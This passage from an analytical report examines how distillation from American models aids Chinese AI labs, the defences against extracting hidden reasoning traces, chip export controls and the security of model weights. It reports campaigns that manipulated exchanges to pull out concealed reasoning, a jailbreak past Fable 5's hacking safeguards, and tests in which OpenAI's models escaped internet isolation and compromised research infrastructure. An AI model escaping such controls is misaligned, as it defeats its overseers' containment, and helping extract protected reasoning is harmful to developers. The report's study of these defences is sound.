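That leaves distillation, for which Epoch AI found the best case. Its main evidence is a set of models made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In the table, size is the number of weights used to produce each token. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

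| Model | Size (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation let these students reach a given GPQA score with several times less computing power for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For a given MATH score, they needed at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI distrusts the gain because it varies so much between tests. The table also shows that a student's size matters more for some skills than for others. The 7-billion-weight student scored 95 percent as high as R1 on MATH but only 69 percent as high on GPQA, presumably because a small model can learn how to work through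 a problem more easily than it can store a large body of science.

Epoch AI therefore looked for examples that covered a wider range of abilities, and found two rough ones. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

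One of these examples measures a reduction in data and the other a reduction in the number of weights. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a sixfold cut in either would cut computation sixfold if nothing else changed, but other things do change. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

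With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a threefold gain from distillation is worth about five months and a sixfold gain nearly nine. A threefold gain would be enough to explain why Zhipu trailed OpenAI by less than expected from its spending on chips, though there are other possible explanations.

The loss from ending distillation would probably be smaller than these figures, because a lab would keep the transcripts it already had and could switch to another teacher. Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, reports that the teams behind the best fully open training recipes have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Open-weight models may also be easier to distill from than closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese.

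### Direct measurements

Experiments in 2026 measured the gain from distillation directly, but only in small student models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on reasoning traces from three commercial models. It compared the results with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned only on questions and final answers.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
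|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The reasoning traces greatly improved the student model's scores on the easy problems, but on the harder ones they added only one to five percentage points over training on the answers alone. The student started below 1 percent on school arithmetic, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning to set out an answer in the expected form. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than full traces.

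A second experiment, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, found that a model trained on fewer than 920 distilled examples reasoned better than comparable models trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model was more likely to consider a problem from several angles. Anthropic also reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but its September report gives no scores.

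These results are hard to extrapolate to Kimi K3, which is over 900 times the size of the Llama student and was already competent before any fine-tuning. An informative experiment would train the same frontier-scale model twice, with and without outputs from American models, but this would be very expensive, and no lab appears to have published one.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

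In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and credit it with much shorter development times. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence, since a lab might collect millions of answers simply because they are cheap.

Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, long after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions of V3. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release. natolambert thinks the timing makes any effect from Fable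 5 unlikely.

It isn't impossible, since fine-tuning comes late in development and labs can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, an attempt on Fable that Zhipu abandoned.

Officials and people close to the Chinese labs also disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

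The best technical argument against the agencies' view is that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of what the best models can do. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage, as Lambert explains in Interconnects, so the lab needs chips for it however many transcripts it has collected. Distilled examples give the student a better starting point, but they aren't essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with rougher results.

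Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks it still helps most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark. A few good answers from an American model could improve the lab's own model enough that some of its attempts succeed.

This argument is persuasive about training on answers, but American models help with reinforcement learning in other ways. Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for its models, and Zhipu used it to judge its models' outputs. Lambert considers the grading unimportant because the samples were few and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. He was responding partly to small numbers disclosed by Anthropic, and DeepSeek's reported traffic has since grown a great deal, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of it was grading.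 Using American models to write code and build practice environments also speeds up research, even when none of their answers enter the training data.

On balance, the agencies' evidence is not strong enough to support calling distillation "core". Epoch AI's several-fold guess is compatible with most of what Lambert says, because distillation can save a lab a lot of computation and still leave it with most of the work to do.

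### Why some labs distill more than others

Interconnected, a blog on technology in China and the United States, attributes Chinese labs' distillation to a shortage of good data. American labs buy worked examples from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and other professionals to produce them. China has no comparable industry, and one team there told Interconnected that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. According to the blog, independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have to distill because they lack good data, whereas labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent can draw on their parent companies' products.

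When the blog made this argument, Anthropic hadn't yet publicly accused any lab inside a large Chinese technology company of distillation. It has since attributed the biggest campaign it has reported to Alibaba and another to Xiaomi. Having a rich parent company doesn't stop a lab from distilling, perhaps because a model can't learn to write software from shopping records and video clips. The blog's argument about consequences is stronger. China could build its own data industry if its labs were willing to pay for one, which would be far easier than building an EUV machine. The blog therefore predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent labs.

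Lambert adds a financial motive. A Chinese lab may have more money than it can spend on chips, because the chips aren't for sale. Buying answers through an API is then one of the few ways to benefit from more computing power, since the teacher model runs on American hardware. This would apply to Alibaba as much as to Moonshot.

### What converging benchmarks cannot prove

SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmark data alone can't show whether Chinese models gain on American ones through distillation, better engineering or more chips. It reads the Epoch Capabilities Index as showing a gap of roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The security agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so the gap widened during about the first year of those campaigns. Distillation may still have helped, because the gap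 might have widened further without it.

Benchmarks may also overstate a distilled model's ability. A lab chooses its prompts to teach particular skills, and if popular tests measure those skills, the scores will rise faster than general ability. A White House memorandum in April 2026 similarly stated that models distilled without permission can match the original on selected benchmarks but fall short of its full performance.

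Lebovic (2026) says in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, and gives the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. Student models have overtaken their teachers inside American companies too. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling Opus well. A Chinese model that beats an American one may therefore still have gained a great deal from distilling it.

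## Can access to models and weights be denied?

To stop a rival from learning from its models, a developer can block the rival's accounts, keep its own best models off the market, or guard the weights against theft. American companies do some of each, mostly voluntarily. The main exception is a June 2026 government order that led Anthropic to take two models offline for nearly three weeks.

### Blocking users

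A regional ban depends on what the developer can find out about a customer, such as where its requests come from, who pays for the account and who owns the company. Chinese labs have got round these bans with false accounts and through resellers. A reseller buys access to a model and passes on requests from many customers, so the developer sees one busy account and not the lab behind it. Identity checks can expose a false name, but they do little about a real customer who resells. They can't prevent the sale of old transcripts, because the model has already answered those requests.

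Developers therefore also try to make each answer less useful for training, starting with the reasoning trace. According to Interconnects, some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's traces, but Google quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun in the first week of July 2026, to recover such hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to bring the reasoning out, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations.

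Anthropic has added several defences since the summer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes a two-stage classifier that recognises requests aimed at the hidden reasoning. Anthropic also restricted the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts. Since 31 August, a feature called "preserved thinking" has prevented customers with new API accounts from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

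Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives "early evidence" that its new safeguards cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 percent. The figure measures "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic estimated it from activity on its own platform, so it excludes campaigns the company didn't notice. It also leaves out ordinary answers, which a lab can still collect and train on. Anthropic concedes that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the safeguards together, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

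OpenAI published its own results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In an internal test, attackers extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to an automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), which also reports six attacking models.

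A lab can try thousands of tricks and keep only the few that work, so even if the average success rate is 0.2 percent, one trick could work nearly every time until the developer notices it. An attacker would need about 500 tries per success, compared with about two before, only if every attempt had the same chance. How fast the developer reacts probably matters more than the average.

### What blocking costs honest customers

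Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Those requests can still be a large share of everything the classifiers block. In a hypothetical example, one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch 95 percent of these. With a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent, they would block 950 attempts and 999 legitimate requests out of every million, so just over half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

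Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including some it blocks as distillation. This makes repeated distillation attempts more expensive for a lab, but some customers blocked by mistake also pay for answers they never got. Some developers have had to rewrite software that worked with Claude because of the new restrictions.

O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning traces also reduces safety, because a trace is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong, and without it an agent may run longer before anyone notices. OpenAI hides exact traces because they transfer more skill to models trained on them. In its experiment with coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries. Both points seem right, and a developer could partly reconcile them by showing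 traces only to vetted customers.

### How much a lab can still collect

Some of the campaigns were so large that the 1 percent left after a 99 percent cut would still be useful. The table applies the cuts to the exchanges Anthropic reported in September. The figures are based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and on the assumption that all the text shrinks in the same proportion as the reasoning. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1.

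| Lab and period | Tokens before (billions) | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 1,510 to 3,775 | 151 to 378 | 15 to 38 |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 230 to 575 | 23 to 58 | 2.3 to 5.8 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 121 to 303 | 12 to 30 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 34 to 85 | 3.4 to 8.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Every lab except perhaps Zhipu would have far more than 4 billion tokens after a 90 percent cut, but only Alibaba clearly would after a 99 percent cut. Much of this text is repetition, and if only a tenth were useful, a 99 percent cut would leave even Alibaba at or below the R1 threshold. A model at today's frontier probably also needs more varied examples than R1 did. It therefore matters a lot whether the cut is closer to 90 or 99 percent, and Anthropic's estimate doesn't show which.

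### What the law could add

American law gives developers little help against foreign distillers. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed, because a customer who collects a model's answers hasn't obtained a secret in the usual sense. Breaking the terms of service isn't theft either. Using false identities or other tricks to evade access limits could support a claim under computer-fraud law, but the people responsible are mostly in China. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, notes that American prosecutors would struggle to reach them.

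Congress is instead considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would penalise foreign companies through export controls and sanctions. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, and Hansen (2026) was still urging its enactment in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen also wants the government to put the labs involved on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any Chinese lab over distillation by mid-October.

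A listing would hurt a lab only to the extent that it still depends on American suppliers. It might deter Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a small lab that already gets its chips through intermediaries. It wouldn't make an extraction attempt harder.

Better detection would help more directly. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have NIST, the American standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Shared warnings would be useful because a lab that loses access to Claude can use the same methods on OpenAI's or Google's models.

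In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends both information sharing and penalties. It also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Closing a lab's Claude accounts would therefore not stop it from buying some of what it needs from American companies.

### Holding models back

A lab can't distill a model it can't use. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) explains that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, not to prevent distillation. But the two concerns overlap. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models, and a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards.

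Holding a model back can delay distillers at most until the public gets a comparable one. The public got Fable 5, a model comparable to Mythos Preview, 63 days after selected partners got Mythos Preview, so the restriction delayed distillers by at most about two months. The delay was probably shorter, since they could still learn from Anthropic's weaker models and from other companies' best ones.

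A developer that waits two months to release a model gives up revenue that would have paid for chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lost sales left it with 20 percent less computing power for its next model. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, this would set the developer back by ln 1.25 / ln 12 years, or about one month, which would cancel half of the largest possible gain from the wait. The setback may be smaller, because investors can cover a short gap in revenue and the developer's own researchers can use the model in the meantime. But if another American company releases an equally good model during the wait, the first company loses customers and distillers can train on the other company's model instead.

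### The order of June 2026

The government once forced a much stricter denial. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Steptoe cites reporting that ties it to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

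The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* notes that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It also applied to foreigners inside the United States, and a shared cloud service has no ready way to sort its users by citizenship, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, though the letter contained no details. The company argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access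 on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The order added very little to existing restrictions on China because Anthropic already barred Chinese customers. The only Chinese users affected were those with concealed access, who lost it for 19 days. Allies and American companies lost access for just as long. The episode showed that the Commerce Department can cut off access to a model within hours, without a new law. But the department could use that power selectively only if developers knew their users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

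### Guarding weights

Stealing a model's weights would be worth more than training on any realistic number of its answers. The thief would have the whole model, including skills that the collected answers don't show. They could read its full reasoning and the probability it gives to every token, train away its safeguards, and use it to train other models without classifiers or account limits.

The files are also fairly small. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over six hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, it would take 26 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

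A shortage of chips would only partly limit what the thief could do next. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could hold a model of that size, with some more for working space. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If the stolen model used 100 billion weights per token, an invented figure, generating a trillion tokens of reasoning would take 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of a 10^26-operation training run. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, but even at 8 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s could generate those tokens in about a month.

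With few chips, the thief still couldn't serve the model to hundreds of millions of people or run very large numbers of agents. The weights also wouldn't come with the training data, practice environments or code needed to build the next version. A lab six months behind would catch up on the day of the theft, but if it couldn't improve the stolen model, it would be six months behind again half a year later. It would probably fall less far behind than that, because it could keep training the stolen model.

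Anthropic's stated protection for its model weights does not extend to Chinese intelligence agencies, the threat that matters most here. In May 2025 the company adopted its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4, with security measures meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers such as criminals. Anthropic described this as a precaution and expected its first implementation to be imperfect.

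Incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in the security around model weights, though none is known to have led to their theft. Hansen cites OpenAI's account of July tests in which its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure. In October, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A recording could still reveal research methods, which a rival can copy without the weights.

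Also in October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by the security firm Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion hadn't reached weights or source code, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. Business systems are usually easier to enter than the machines that hold weights, so the intrusion is weak evidence about how secure the weights are. It does suggest that a well-funded state could gain initial access to a leading lab's systems.

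### When the weights are already public

None of these measures affects models whose weights are free to download. The best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind the American frontier, and any lab can train its own models on Kimi's outputs without needing an account that a provider could close. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that the United States has no open alternative that matches them on price and performance.

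Denying access to American models would most affect Moonshot, the leading Chinese lab and therefore the one that determines how far China lags. If Zhipu or Xiaomi lost access to Claude, it could learn from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and fall only slightly further behind. Moonshot would gain little from a model it already owns, so it would still need American models to learn from something better. The other labs could be affected later, since a slower Moonshot would release weaker models for them to copy.

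### How much delay to expect

If distillation cuts the computing power needed by three to six times, losing it entirely would delay a Chinese lab by about five to nine months. Realistic defences won't remove the whole gain, because labs keep the transcripts they have, can still collect ordinary answers, and will get some reasoning past the classifiers. A reasonable guess is that a threefold gain would shrink to twofold, or a sixfold gain to threefold. The delays would then be ln 1.5 / ln 12 and ln 2 / ln 12 years, or about two and three months, a little over a third of the delay from losing distillation entirely. The remaining gain is the weakest part of this estimate, because no published experiment has tested it on a frontier-scale model.

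The full delay would appear only in models that labs train after their stored transcripts are out of date, probably from early 2027. It wouldn't keep growing, because losing a teacher model lowers a lab's effective compute only once. The delay would probably last six months to a year before labs found new tricks or bought better data. The developers will have to keep changing their defences to maintain a delay of even two or three months.

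## How much computing power do limits on chip sales take away?

Limits on chip sales leave a Chinese lab with fewer or weaker chips, while blocking distillation makes the chips it has less productive. For most of the time since October 2022, the United States has limited the performance of the chips Nvidia may sell in China, and Nvidia has designed new chips to fit just inside each limit. The United States has never cut China off from Nvidia completely.

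### What the thresholds measure

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020, reached both limits. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

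Nvidia kept the chips' arithmetic speed but slowed the connections between them to 400 gigabytes a second. It sold the modified A100 as the A800 and the modified H100 as the H800. Slow connections matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes both chips as barely downgraded. For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that matched the world's best in arithmetic speed.

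The October 2023 revision replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. This makes it harder to get around the TPP limit by using many small chips. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Neither version of the rule limited how fast a chip reads its own memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

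The table compares each chip with the best one Nvidia sold elsewhere at the time. The sales figures for chips before the H200 come from ChinaTalk and are based largely on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Best chip elsewhere | Arithmetic speed against it | Memory speed against it | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 100% | 100% | 198,000 | 62,000 |
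| A800 | To October 2023 | H100 | 32% | 61% | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | To October 2023 | H100 | 100% | 100% | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | H200, then B200 | 15%, then 7% | 83%, then 50% | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| H200 | From January 2026, by licence | B300 | 44% | 60% | About 20,000 by August 2026 | 20,000 |

With a few AMD chips, legal purchases before the H200 came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 395,000 to 570,000.

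The H20 row allows a rough estimate of how much computing power the 2023 rule took away. If Chinese companies had bought the same number of H100s instead, they would have gained nearly 1.3 million more H100-equivalents. But H100s cost more. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the price of an H20 at $11,500, so the H20s cost about $17 billion in total. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the H100's original retail price as $44,000. At that price, the same budget would have bought 390,000 H100s, so the loss was only about 170,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably well above that, since large customers pay less than retail and would have spent more on a better chip.

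A limit on each chip's performance doesn't stop a customer from buying more chips. Seven H20s can do as much arithmetic as one H100, though they need more power and wiring. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which ones. The January 2026 rule on the H200 also caps the quantity.

### Why the H20 was good at inference

A chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. For a hypothetical model with 50 billion one-byte weights, the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so each pass takes 12.5 milliseconds and a single user gets up to 80 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, which allows up to 66. Each token also requires about 10^11 operations, but the H20 finishes these in a third of a millisecond, so its limited computing power hardly matters when serving one user.

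The H100 is faster when a server answers many people at once, because one pass through the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In this example, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users and the H100 at about 300. With enough users, the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. In practice, each conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many a chip can handle at once, and the chip has to read each conversation separately. Long conversations therefore favour the H20.

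The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China's chips can serve. It may also understate their value for training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text. A limit on arithmetic performance restricts a lab less when more of its training consists of generating text.

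### What China holds

| What the estimate covers | Date | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips sold worldwide | End of 2025 | About 20 million | Epoch AI |
| Google's chips | End of 2025 | About 5 million | Epoch AI |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented chips | About the end of 2025 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | ChinaTalk |
| Chips Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 1 million | Epoch AI |

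The lower Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's data. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owns. Their share has fallen over time. ChinaTalk's figure is higher mainly because it includes about a million H100-equivalents of rented computing power and 452,000 of smuggled chips. It also counts chips from several Chinese chipmakers besides Huawei. The two estimates match on legal Nvidia purchases and on Huawei because ChinaTalk took those numbers from Epoch AI.

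A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from what Chinese AI services and training runs need and also arrives at 2.8 million. This is weak confirmation, because the total depends on an assumption that only 20 percent of all Chinese chips are running at a given moment. The article divides its minimum estimate of 558,000 H100-equivalents by that share, so 10 percent would give 5.6 million and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the chips actually running, about 270,000, by the same 20 percent gives roughly 1.4 million.

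### What one lab can gather for a training run

National chip totals are a poor guide to frontier training, because a lab can train only on chips that it controls and that sit close enough together. Most of China's chips serve customers, and dozens of developers share the rest. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that all training in China needs the equivalent of 128,000 H100s in dedicated clusters. According to IFP, xAI's Colossus fleet alone had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips in June 2025. Together, these are equivalent to about 276,000 H100s.

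The same article estimates China's yearly training compute at about 298 million H100-hours. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million, so that is enough for four runs. Even if the five largest Chinese labs split all of it equally, none would have enough for one such run a year. However, the estimate extrapolates from DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 and may be too low for 2026. A lab can also switch chips from inference to training for a few weeks.

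American developers have far more to draw on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. On a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is an average of up to 2 million each. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 in late 2025, judging by a comparison in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls.)

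The gap in spending is similar. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the smaller spender of the two spent less than a twentieth as much as Anthropic. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than MiniMax or Zhipu, and chip supply limits them more than money does.

### Signs of the shortage

Training runs are smaller in China than in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. It finds that the gap in training computation between the two countries has since grown, though not dramatically.

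A chip shortage probably reduces experiments more than final training runs, because a lab can cut experiments first. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

People at Chinese labs describe the chip shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put a great deal of its own into research. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap with the United States may be widening. These remarks fit the spending figures. Lab leaders do have reasons to complain, since complaints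 can bring subsidies and excuse a weak model, but it's hard to see why a company would tell its customers about a shortage it didn't have.

Some companies ration their Nvidia chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep theirs for training and run inference on Huawei's chips, according to Blablová and Rahman.

Evidence of late releases is weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported on 29 November 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027. It also reported that Moonshot might release major models every 12 months or more instead of every six. Both are forecasts, and a delay alone wouldn't show whether limits on chip sales were responsible, because American developers had also tightened their defences against distillation that autumn and Washington had just restricted rented chips.

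### DeepSeek as a counter-example

DeepSeek is the main reason to doubt that fewer chips mean worse models. It reported training V3 in 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which 2,000 chips could supply in 58 days. Its R1 model came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1 and took perhaps a tenth as much computation to train.

Some of this came from new methods. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of a conversation that a model keeps in memory, so each chip can serve more users. Group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. This avoids the second large model that many older methods need to estimate how good each answer should be. A lab with plenty of chips has less reason to look for such savings, and Epoch AI grants that scarcity can push a lab towards risky ideas that succeed.

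Labs with more chips gain from efficiency too, though. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and a lab with ten times as many chips can adopt them and still have ten times DeepSeek's effective compute. Some improvements help the larger lab more. One example from Epoch AI is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run. Most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power.

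V3 is also an odd test of the controls, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the 2022 rule failed to stop. The reported hours may also be too low. ChinaTalk multiplies them by 1.5, on the view that Chinese labs have reason to understate how many chips they use. DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a lab can follow closely with a tenth of the computing power, but DeepSeek might have done better with the full amount.

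### Why Chinese software still favours Nvidia

A Chinese lab that loses an Nvidia chip loses more than the chip's rated computing power, because it can't simply move its work to Huawei chips. Nvidia's CUDA software turns a researcher's code into instructions for the chip and includes a library of carefully tuned routines. It has many users and over fifteen years of corrections. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Developers describe CANN as unstable and badly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them rewrite their code.

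Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, a single Huawei Ascend 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, or roughly 80 percent of its theoretical maximum. Long runs on thousands of chips are harder, since one crash can stop them all. IFP reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the government made it use Huawei's chips.

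The software for Chinese chips is improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes these chips already serving popular models and starting to be used for training. Most of the work of switching to them is one-time, so switching should get easier as more labs do it.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia

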